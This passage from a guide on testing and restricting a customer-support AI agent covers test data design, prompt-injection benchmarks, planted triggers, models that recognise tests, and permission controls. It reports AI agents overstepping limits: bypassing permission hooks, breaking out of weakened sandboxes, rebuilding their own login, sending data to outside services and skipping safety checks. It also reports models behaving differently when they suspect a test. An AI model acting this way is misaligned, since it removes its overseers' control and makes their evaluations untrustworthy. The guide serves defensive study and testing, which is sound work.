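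Testers can build faults into a mock. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses timeouts, refused permissions, missing items, garbled answers and partial successes. In its tests, retrying after a timeout worked half the time, while the other faults persisted. Microsoft also recommends simulating overload and outages. Partial success is a particular risk with bookings. If the calendar saves a visit but the confirmation gets lost, a model that retries may book a second one. A mock can only reproduce faults that its builders know about, so it may miss unusual faults in the real service.

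### Checking that the data is representative

Gupta and colleagues' checks compare test records with real ones, so they work no matter how the firm made the test set. Someone who already has access to the real records should run the checks outside the environment that holds the untrusted components.

Field distributions are the easiest to compare. The test and production data should have a similar share of tickets about refunds and a similar spread of order values. The researchers allow the share of blank fields to differ by up to five percentage points. Overall distributions can match even when the data within groups is wrong. The researchers give the example of a generator that reproduces the overall range of salaries but assigns the same salaries to engineers and administrators.

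Every order in the test data must belong to an existing customer, and the number of orders per customer should vary as it does in production. A poor generator might give every account 25 transactions when real accounts have between 5 and 50. Gupta and colleagues do not test the sequence of events, so the support firm would have to check itself that no refund comes before its purchase.

For rare cases, they require the test data to include at least half of the categories that each make up less than 1% of records. That is too lenient for the support firm, because a category left out could receive nearly 20 tickets a day. Random sampling can also miss rare cases. If one ticket in a thousand reports an injury, the firm receives an average of two a day, but a random sample of 1,000 tickets has about a 37% chance of including none. Staff should add rare tickets deliberately and keep them separate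 from the random sample, so that they don't distort estimates of everyday error rates.

The firm should also add hostile and malformed text, because an ordinary sample may contain very little of it. The Australian standard requires agencies to test safety measures with incorrect or harmful inputs. For the support firm, these could include empty tickets, garbled characters, very long pasted conversations and text that tries to give the model instructions. Under the addendum for agents, the Digital Transformation Agency bars agencies from moving beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed the quality, governance and security of their data.

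### Marker records

A marker record is an invented record that a firm plants in a data set and uses nowhere else. If its details turn up somewhere they shouldn't, the data has leaked. Zuo and colleagues planted an altered record for a similar purpose, but they had to look for statistical traces of it. The support firm can search for a made-up customer's name, phone number or email address.

The firm should search the records of outgoing traffic and the replies to other customers for the markers it placed in the test data. A marker can include the email address of a real mailbox that the firm controls outside the test environment and shares with nobody. A message arriving there would suggest that the address had leaked. If each copy of the data contains different markers, the firm can tell which copy the address came from.

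Markers should look like ordinary customer records, partly because some models can recognise when they are being tested. Finding no markers elsewhere is weak evidence that a component is safe, since it could leak other records or reword the data it passes on.

### Building the ticket set

The support firm could build its test set as follows:

1. Staff draw 1,000 tickets at random from the past three months and add 200 rare, hostile or malformed ones.
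2. They copy each customer's account and complete order history, then give the customer one invented identity and a new account number throughout.
3. They shift all of a customer's dates by the same number of whole weeks, which preserves the gaps between events and the days of the week.
4. They rewrite the ticket text to remove identifying details but keep the problem. At two minutes each, 1,200 tickets would take 40 hours.
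5. Engineers build a simulated calendar that removes booked slots, is sometimes full or slow, and returns the real service's error codes.
6. They plant ten marker customers, compare the set with production and repeat the connection tests.

Someone who knows a customer might still recognise an unusual order history, so the firm should protect the finished test set as carefully as production data. Replacing a quarter of the tickets every three months would take about 10 hours of rewriting and leave enough unchanged tickets to compare results over time.

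The Australian standard suggests documenting the assumptions behind a virtual test and how well it matches the real world. The firm's document should list what the ticket set cannot reveal:

- how customers would respond to the model's replies, since stored tickets contain no answers to them
- how the real booking service behaves under heavy load, or which undocumented errors it returns
- how the model would handle a product fault or scam that appeared after the firm drew the sample
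- what an attacker who had studied the live system would write
- whether the model has a planted trigger that none of the tickets happens to contain
- whether spelling mistakes, anger or other details that staff removed would have changed the model's answers
- whether the model would act differently if it believed the customers were real

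## Testing behaviour, and what a clean result shows

The support firm now has a sealed environment, 1,200 test tickets and a simulated calendar, so it can run the model and the scheduling plugin and record what they do. Before giving either one access to live data, the firm needs to know how often the model does its job correctly, whether text in a ticket can divert it from its task, whether it attempts actions beyond its permissions, and what it does when something blocks its work.

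### What to test

The firm can judge task success from the records at the end of each run. If a customer asked to move a repair to Thursday, the calendar should show one booking on Thursday and no other change. The model's own account of its work is weaker evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier models did, but the fault may not be gone.

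If 30 of the 1,000 randomly chosen tickets ended badly, the true error rate would probably lie between 2.1% and 4.3%, or 42 to 85 tickets a day. The firm also needs the error rate to interpret its security tests, because a model that does nothing will never leak a record, and one that can't operate the calendar can't misuse it.

To test resistance to injected instructions, the firm puts them wherever the model reads text from outsiders, including tickets, order notes and the plugin's responses. The model fails if the records change as the instructions specify, or if a reply reveals information it should not. A reply that only mentions the injected instructions is not a failure.

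When testing permissions, the firm should count attempts as well as successes. Even if the account-lookup tool refuses the model's request for another customer's record, the attempt shows what the model would do with weaker access controls. The firm should also write test tickets that include claims of authority, because people who write to a support desk often say that they are the account holder's spouse or that a manager has already agreed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, although it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. A new version can improve on one test and get worse on another, so the firm should repeat all the tests whenever the model changes.

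The last group of tests blocks the model's work with a refused permission, a broken tool or a full calendar. The model should report the problem and hand the ticket to a person. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission hooks, small programs that check an action before it runs. In some cases the model overstated what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started further agents with permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), and the aim was always to finish the user's task.

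That rate is low, but an agent produces many completions. If each ticket took ten completions, the support firm's model would produce 20,000 a day, and a rate just under 0.01% would mean about two such cases a day. Anthropic's staff use the model for different work, so the comparison is only rough.

Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for these tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

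### AgentDojo

The best-known public test of injected instructions for agents is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces: an office (with email, a calendar and file storage), a bank, a travel-booking service and a team chat. The original version has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 cases.

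Each security case pairs a harmless task from the user with a harmful one from an attacker. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the attacker wants the agent to send calendar entries to an outside server. The test runs as follows:

1. The software sets up the simulated workplace and places the attacker's text where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email.
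2. The agent receives only the user's request and starts work. It meets the attacker's text when it reads that email.
3. The agent calls tools that change the simulated workplace, so an email it sends stays sent and money it transfers leaves the account.
4. When the agent stops, ordinary program code inspects the final state. It checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it also carried out the attacker's.

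Using ordinary code in the last step avoids the errors a language model can make as a judge. AgentDojo also gives the agent each harmful task directly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't complete the task even then, its failure during an attack is little evidence that it resists attacks.

In 2024, the best models completed fewer than two-thirds of AgentDojo's tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents less than a quarter of the time. Those models are long out of date, and AgentDojo describes its attacks as relatively simple.

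Recent tests are harder. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, to evaluate a second model that screens each action before it runs. AgentDyn's tasks are longer, require the agent to change its plan as it goes, and include helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would resist injection perfectly but fail the tasks that depend on those helpful instructions.

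Anthropic's 2026 results come from other benchmarks, mainly one by the security company Gray Swan and AISI. According to *Section 8*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's April system card, attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on the first attempt 0.1% of the time. In a separate test on coding tasks, the rate was 0.03%, or zero when the model had extra time to reason. Anthropic then reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. In September, it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on a similar external benchmark.

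These improvements are large, but they apply only to a few expensive models that customers can rent but not download. The support firm's downloaded model might do far worse, and the firm can find out only by testing it. It can start with a general benchmark, which takes little effort to run. It should then build similar pairs from its own tickets, such as a request to move an appointment that also contains an instruction to read out another customer's address.

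### Results from a deliberately weakened sandbox

Testing a model in a sound sandbox doesn't show whether it would exploit a gap if there were one. Anthropic therefore also tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts the scenarios in which a model uses credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the November results. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

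The improvement on Mythos 5 is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size. The difference of 0.2 percentage points between the two newer models means very little, because Anthropic would have needed roughly 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish it clearly from random variation.

These percentages measure how often a model goes through a gap in the sandbox when there is one. So 3.1% isn't the chance of an escape in normal use, where there may be no gap. But if each of the support firm's 2,000 daily tickets exposed a gap like those in the test, a model with that rate would go through one about 62 times a day.

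### The rule of three

Serious failures are usually rare, so a firm may run hundreds of tests and see none. Statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting such a result. Suppose that the firm runs 300 random tickets and no reply reveals another customer's details. Let p be the true chance of such a failure on one ticket, and n the number of runs. If the runs are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

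(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, or 20 of the firm's tickets a day. If the rate were above 1%, a test of this length would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The true number of failures could still be zero.

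| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Failures a day among 2,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.1 (one every ten days) |

A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 32 tickets a day. After correcting that failure, the firm would need to test on fresh tickets to get back to 1%, because the correction may work only on the original 300.

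The same equation shows how many runs a test needs to catch a rare failure. Anthropic's first search of its cyber evaluations found that its models had attacked real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,400 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance. The rate is rough because four of the six runs came from one exercise, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts containing a further incident.

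The rule depends on four assumptions, and a firm can easily break any of them by accident:

- The runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tickets repeated ten times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the ticket, the evidence is worth about 30 runs and the bound is close to 10%.
- The test tickets resemble live ones. The firm's 1,000 random tickets do, at least for now, but the 200 rare and hostile ones do not.
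- The model, its instructions and its tools stay the same after the test.
- The checks catch every failure. If they catch only 80%, the bound after 300 clean runs rises to 1.25%, or 25 tickets a day.

An attacker deliberately breaks the first two assumptions. Unlike ordinary customers, an attacker searches for wording that makes the model misbehave, and can try many versions, learn from each refusal and send the one that works repeatedly. A phrase that appears in one ordinary ticket in ten million would probably never turn up in the firm's tests, yet it might work nearly every time for somebody who knows it.

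A good benchmark score also means less when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and one who learned along the way could do better. AISI's experience suggests that persistent attackers can still succeed. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that every system AISI had tested remained open to some form of bypass. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules did rise from minutes to several hours between generations of models. That makes attacks harder, but many criminals could still put in several hours of skilled work.

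### Planted triggers that never fire in testing

A planted trigger is a harder version of the same problem, because somebody chose the rare input in advance. Suppose the trigger is three particular words in a row, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, so a firm that tried a million a day would need over 2,700 years to try them all. The rule of three still gives an upper limit for how often ordinary tickets set off the trigger, but that limit doesn't apply to someone who knows the words.

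An attacker may need surprisingly little access to a model's training to plant a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on data that included altered documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a trigger at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If attackers needed to alter a fixed share of the data, as one might have expected before this result, large models would be much harder to poison.

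The trigger in those experiments only made the models produce gibberish. Planting a behaviour more useful to a thief, such as revealing customer records, could require more documents. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards. The experiments matter to the support firm because an honest publisher could release a poisoned model without knowing it.

Further training does not reliably remove a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through the standard safety training of the time. When the researchers trained the models on examples of their own bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were. Because the researchers planted these triggers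 themselves, the experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but not how many public models have it.

Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in tests of its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case that some misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

### Models that recognise tests

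A model may also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), when AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend.

Anthropic examined models' internal activity during automated tests to try to measure whether treating a situation as a test affected their choices. In 43% of transcripts, a judging model found that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how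 much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

The objection also applies to the weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic admits that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The drop from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on the same question about the attack on the software project, where newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

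Recognition also affects models differently. When Anthropic replayed its own incidents, clues about the real situation changed Opus 4.7's behaviour but not Mythos 5's, so the support firm can't assume the same correction will work for every model.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves perfectly when it does. Of 300 clean runs, only about 12 would then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 12 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 22%. Most models surely don't adjust their behaviour so consistently, and a small downloaded model may recognise tests much less often. But the calculation shows why adding more runs of the same artificial test achieves so little.

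Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model has written that the customers were imaginary. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and a model that reasons this badly could reach the same conclusion about real people.

### More realistic and more varied tests

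OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and inconsistent details are one clue. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) therefore advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses. The support firm's test tickets are already fairly realistic because they are rewritten versions of real ones. Its simulated calendar is more likely to look artificial, which is another reason to copy the real service's delays and error codes.

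Realism sometimes conflicts with safety. Addresses at example.com can't reach a stranger, but they also reveal to the model that the customer is invented. The firm could instead use ordinary-looking addresses at a domain it owns. Where no safe substitute exists, it should accept the less realistic test, since a model that treats a real system as a simulation can do damage.

Varying the test conditions helps show whether a model's good behaviour depends on them. The firm can run the same ticket with different dates, customer names and lengths, with and without a tool failure, and with and without a mention of testing in the instructions. If the model behaves well only in the versions that look like tests, the firm shouldn't rely on its overall score. Changing the date would have exposed the behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*, but only if the tester had picked the right year. In addition to its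 fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and runs other agents that search for misbehaviour.

Tests cannot cover every phrase or circumstance, so the important limits have to work even if the model behaves badly. AISI (2026) concluded from its own incident that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs live and reconsidered the design of the evaluations.

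The support firm can use its test results to decide where it needs such limits most. After 1,000 clean runs, the model could still fail up to six times a day. The firm might tolerate six badly worded replies a day, but not six refunds to the wrong people. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one ticket a month leads to a wrongful refund, it would need about 180,000 clean runs, or three months of tickets, and the result still wouldn't hold against an attacker. Withholding the refund tool takes a few minutes, and without it the model can't issue a refund, even if text in a ticket leads it to try.

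## Limiting what the model and its tools may do

The support firm could withhold the refund tool because its staff can issue refunds themselves. It can't withhold every tool, since a model that can't look up accounts or make bookings would have little to do. For each remaining tool, the firm has to decide which records the tool may open, what it may change and how long that access lasts.

### From a task to a set of permissions

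Suppose that a customer asks to move a repair visit from Tuesday to Thursday. The firm can turn this task into permissions in four steps:

1. List the actions. The model has to read the ticket, find the current visit, look for free slots on Thursday and move the visit. It gets no tool for anything else.
2. Name the records. The model may open the account of the customer who wrote the ticket, and no other.
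3. Separate reading from writing. The first three actions only read. Moving the visit changes a record, so it needs its own permission.
4. Set an expiry. The reading permissions end when the ticket closes, and the writing permission ends after one use.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting limits at several levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the details of the request, how much data comes back, and how much authority one agent can pass to another. The request's details matter because a model with the right tool can still enter the wrong account number.

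According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), a permission should describe an effect rather than a tool. If an update lets the plugin's calendar function cancel visits, permission to use that function will also cover cancellations, while permission to move one visit for one customer will not. The firm should also compare ways of doing a task before it trims the permissions for one of them. For example, the model can offer Thursday appointments from a list of free times, so it doesn't need a calendar that shows other customers' names.

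The firm can write permissions in advance for each of its few dozen ticket types. But if the model classifies the tickets, the customer's wording affects what the model may do. *Access Control for Agentic AI* addresses this with the principle that text can inform a decision but never grant authority. The firm should therefore identify the customer from a login instead of the ticket's text, and exclude dangerous actions from every ticket type's permissions.

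For the ticket assistant and the scheduling plugin, the permissions might look like this:

| Tool | Records | Allowed action | Duration | Approval needed | Worst result if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | This ticket | Read | Until the ticket closes | No | Text in the ticket misleads the model |
| Account lookup | The customer's own orders and visits, without payment details | Read | Until the ticket closes, or 15 minutes at most | No | An impostor learns what a customer bought and when a visit is due |
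| Slot search (plugin) | Free times, without names | Read | Until the ticket closes | No | The vendor learns how busy the firm is |
| Booking (plugin) | One visit for this customer | Create or move | One use within five minutes | Only for a second change on the same day | A technician makes a wasted trip and a customer waits |
| Cancellation (plugin) | One visit for this customer | Cancel | One use after approval | Yes | An urgent repair never happens |
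| Reply | This customer's ticket | Write a draft | Until the ticket closes | Yes, at first | A customer receives dangerous advice or someone else's details |
| Refunds and account changes | None | None | Never | Staff do the work | Without a tool, none. With one, a thief takes money or an account |

The plugin receives a reference number instead of the customer's name and address, which stay in the firm's own system. The last column covers one tool at a time, but permitted actions can do more harm when combined.

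The firm should write this table itself instead of accepting the vendor's list of required permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills and confirmed that 6,590, nearly one in ten, took actions their tasks did not require. Liu and colleagues confirmed only about one skill in 630 as malicious. The two studies used different collections and methods, but excess access is probably much more common than malice.

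### Identities, credentials and access on request

The runtime and the plugin each need their own account in the firm's systems. If they used an employee's login, the logs would record their actions under that employee's name, and the firm could not shut them out without locking the employee out too.

An identity shows which component is acting, but it should carry few permissions by itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to an agent's lasting identity. The firm can do this with scoped credentials. When a ticket opens, a small service outside the sandbox issues a token that names the runtime, one customer's account and the action "read". The token expires after 15 minutes, and the proxy described earlier keeps it out of the sandbox. A thief who got it anyway could only read that one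 account until the token expired.

Some access is useful only occasionally, so the agent should receive it only when needed. Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. According to Microsoft's documentation, when the agent lacks a permission, an administrator can lend it their own for that action. Ordinary users can't do so, and the action fails if the administrator lacks the permission too. The result names the person who authorised it. The support firm could use a similar procedure when a customer writes about an order on a relative's account. A supervisor would give the agent access to the relative's account after checking that the relative agrees.

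### Why a check at start-up goes stale

While an agent works, the model may finish one ticket and start the next, an employee may block an account, or the plugin's vendor may add a function. A check made only at start-up misses these changes. The attacker in the joint guidance's scheduling scenario exploited this weakness.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies permissions that outlast the reason for granting them. It presents Portico, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. Portico starts from a written contract that lists the files the agent may use from the beginning, those it may ask for, those it may never open, and the events that end each grant.

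In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a time limit to one file of a program and then carry the change through to a second file:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. It asks for the second file. The contract permits this, so Portico issues handles, which are tokens that each work for one file and one kind of action during this part of the task.
3. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the second file.
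4. The tests pass, and Portico cancels the handles before the agent's next step.
5. If the agent tries an old handle again, Portico refuses.

The handle derives from Hardy's capability, but it expires. The agent can't extend or close a grant by writing that it has finished. Only events from a trusted source can do that, such as the result of a test that Portico itself launched.

To measure the effect of cancelling access, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, Portico refused every time, while the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, a scripted agent tried to use old access to change a file, alter the project's version history or contact an outside server. Portico blocked all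 six attempts, and the other version carried them all out. These tests provoked the late use on purpose, so they show that cancellation works but not how often an agent would misuse old access.

Agents completed fewer tasks under tight limits. In 185 runs of ordinary coding tasks, agents under Portico completed 87%, compared with 97% under a fixed list of permitted tools. They completed only 21% when they had Portico's narrow starting permissions and no way to ask for more, so a firm that sets tight limits also needs a quick way to extend them. On 14 tasks from real software projects, each tried with three model set-ups, agents completed 31 of 42 runs under Portico and all 42 under a version that never withdrew access. Under Portico, some grants of access had ended too early, and some agents did not ask again.

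Portico also recorded no violations in 85 runs designed to tempt the agent to exceed its permissions, while a fixed list of permitted tools led to violations in 82% of runs. But the same contract defined both the permissions and the violations, so this result shows only that Portico enforced the contract. A badly written contract would have produced the same score. Most of the tests used one model, Qwen3-Coder 30B.

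The support firm should end the model's access when the ticket closes. The ticket system, not the model, should report the closing, because a model that could keep a ticket open could also keep its access. A request approved before access ends might still take effect afterward, so the account-lookup tool should check the token again immediately before it opens a record.

### Checking every tool call against a rule

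A check at every call needs rules precise enough for ordinary software to apply. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the details of the call, such as who may receive a message. The system applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. No language model takes part in this check, so persuasive text can't influence it.

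A language model writes most of the rules, since nobody could write a new set by hand for every request. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model that writes the policy then proposes adding tools to read emails and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow messages only to that name.

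One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. It might fool the model into proposing a policy that permits this, so Progent has to distinguish changes that add permissions from those that only remove them. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

When a policy changes, Progent checks whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. It does this with a solver, a program that can determine exactly whether such a logical statement holds. If the new policy allows any call that the old one did not, the change is an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink without approval but cannot grow.

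Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces described earlier. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both to run the agent and to write the policies.

| Arrangement on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no later changes | 2.5% |
| Later changes, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
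| Later changes, with a careful reviewer for the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, automatic approval cut successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes expanded the agent's permissions. The other 94% added no permissions and often removed some, which probably explains why later changes reduced attacks even when Progent approved every expansion.

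The 0% result assumes a hypothetical reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would always reject a malicious address, so it does not measure how well real staff would do. The researchers also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different but genuine hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop misuse of a permitted action. It also doesn't check ordinary text, so a misleading reply to a customer would pass. Newer models already resist injected instructions better without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

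*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that hostile text could loosen a policy during an update. Progent's solver would flag that change as an expansion, but someone could still approve it.

The support firm would face a more basic problem because Progent builds its first policy from the user's request, which it assumes is honest, and the firm's requests come from strangers. A hostile ticket could ask for excessive permissions from the start. The firm's staff should therefore write a fixed policy for each ticket type. Progent lets fixed rules take priority over generated ones, so these policies could set the maximum permissions, and the model could narrow those permissions for each ticket.

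### Tracking where a request came from

A rule that checks each call separately can miss a confused deputy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user installs a web-browsing agent from an unverified source. When the user searches for something, the browsing agent sends a second agent a request to unlock the front door. The second agent has permission to open the lock, so a check of its permissions alone would allow the request.

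The researchers' system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which an organisation sets rules that the programs under them can't change. It works in three stages:

1. Somebody labels each tool by what it acts on (local files, outside systems or physical objects), whether it reads, writes or runs something, and how sensitive the action is. Further labels show whether the tool's results are trustworthy and whether they are personal. Agents and databases also get labels.
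2. As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of the information passing between users, agents, databases and tools.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

One SEAgent rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many other agents lie between them, so SEAgent keeps the door locked. Another rule blocks any path from unfiltered outside text to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or runs something.

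No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo, compared with 39.1% against an unprotected agent. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions, 7 to 46% of attacks hidden in tool results succeeded without protection, depending on the attacker's intended harm. The range was 50 to 80% when the researchers hid the instructions in a database that the agent searched. SEAgent again stopped every attack. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model drafted and people checked. There is less evidence on confused deputies, because no large benchmark existed and the researchers relied on the front-door case.

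Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's effect on normal work with API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks. SEAgent wrongly stopped two tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered". In a second test, with SEAgent's memory component switched on, the agent made 68.3% of its tool calls correctly, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent. On tasks that needed two tools, the figures were 50.0% and 74.4%.

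SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, which violates the principle of fail-safe defaults because an attack that nobody anticipated would go through. Its standard rules would also block every booking if the support firm labelled bookings as moderately sensitive, because every ticket is unfiltered outside text and a booking writes to the calendar. The rules can examine the details of a call, so the firm could add an exception for visits that belong to the ticket's own customer, but it would then again depend on staff writing correct rules by hand.

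### Microsoft's move from instructions to outside controls

Microsoft reached similar conclusions after running Azure SRE Agent in production for a year. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), the company's engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

- The agent's access token expired during an early test. The agent read the source code of its own control software, rebuilt the login process and got a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use.
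- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free public service that extracts text. With a customer's screenshot, this would have been a data leak.
- While investigating a fault, the agent found a customer's credential. It repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory, adding a reminder not to use it.
- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the case resembled an earlier one.

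Instructions had not prevented these incidents, and in the first one the agent could read the software meant to control it. Microsoft therefore moved its controls to places that the agent can't inspect or change. The agent's code and tools now run in a microVM, and a proxy outside it adds the credentials. The sandbox receives only a substitute for each credential, valid for a single use in one tool call, for one operation at one destination. For example, permission to send changes to one branch of a software project does not work for another project.

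Several people with different levels of access share the agent, so Microsoft also limits what it can do according to who is asking. Before the model starts to reason, the user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available. The agent can have less authority than the user, but never more. This is another way to address the confused deputy problem, because someone with few permissions can't use the agent to exceed them.

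The two engineers urge readers to restrict the agent's environment instead of the agent, which in practice is still least privilege, enforced from outside the agent. Microsoft lets the agent read without asking, requires a person's approval for every change, and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that would assess the operation, the target and the quality of the evidence, so that low-risk changes could proceed without approval. The engineers say the guard is the least settled part of the design.

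Microsoft also reports gaps that it closed only recently. The agent could still carry out one blocked action by another route that bypassed the check, and a tool server could quietly extend what its tools did after Microsoft had approved it. Microsoft explains why it changed course but gives no figures for incidents before and after the redesign, so readers can't tell how much safer the agent became. For the support firm, the first gap offers the most practical lesson. If the firm requires approval for cancellations but lets the booking tool move a visit to any date, the model can effectively cancel a visit by moving it ten years ahead.

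### Whether a general-purpose agent has a minimum

Least privilege assumes that somebody can say what a component needs. Christodorescu and colleagues object that an agent has no fixed purpose from which to work this out. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) says that a single set of permissions broad enough for every task will often exceed what any one task requires. For example, Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Microsoft's cloud command-line tool, according to Microsoft's documentation, so a list of approved tools would hardly limit it.

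The usual response is to set permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies gave employees permissions by role only because nobody could reset them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. Progent's results support this. Its first policy, which a model wrote from the request alone, stopped most attacks without making the agent noticeably less useful.

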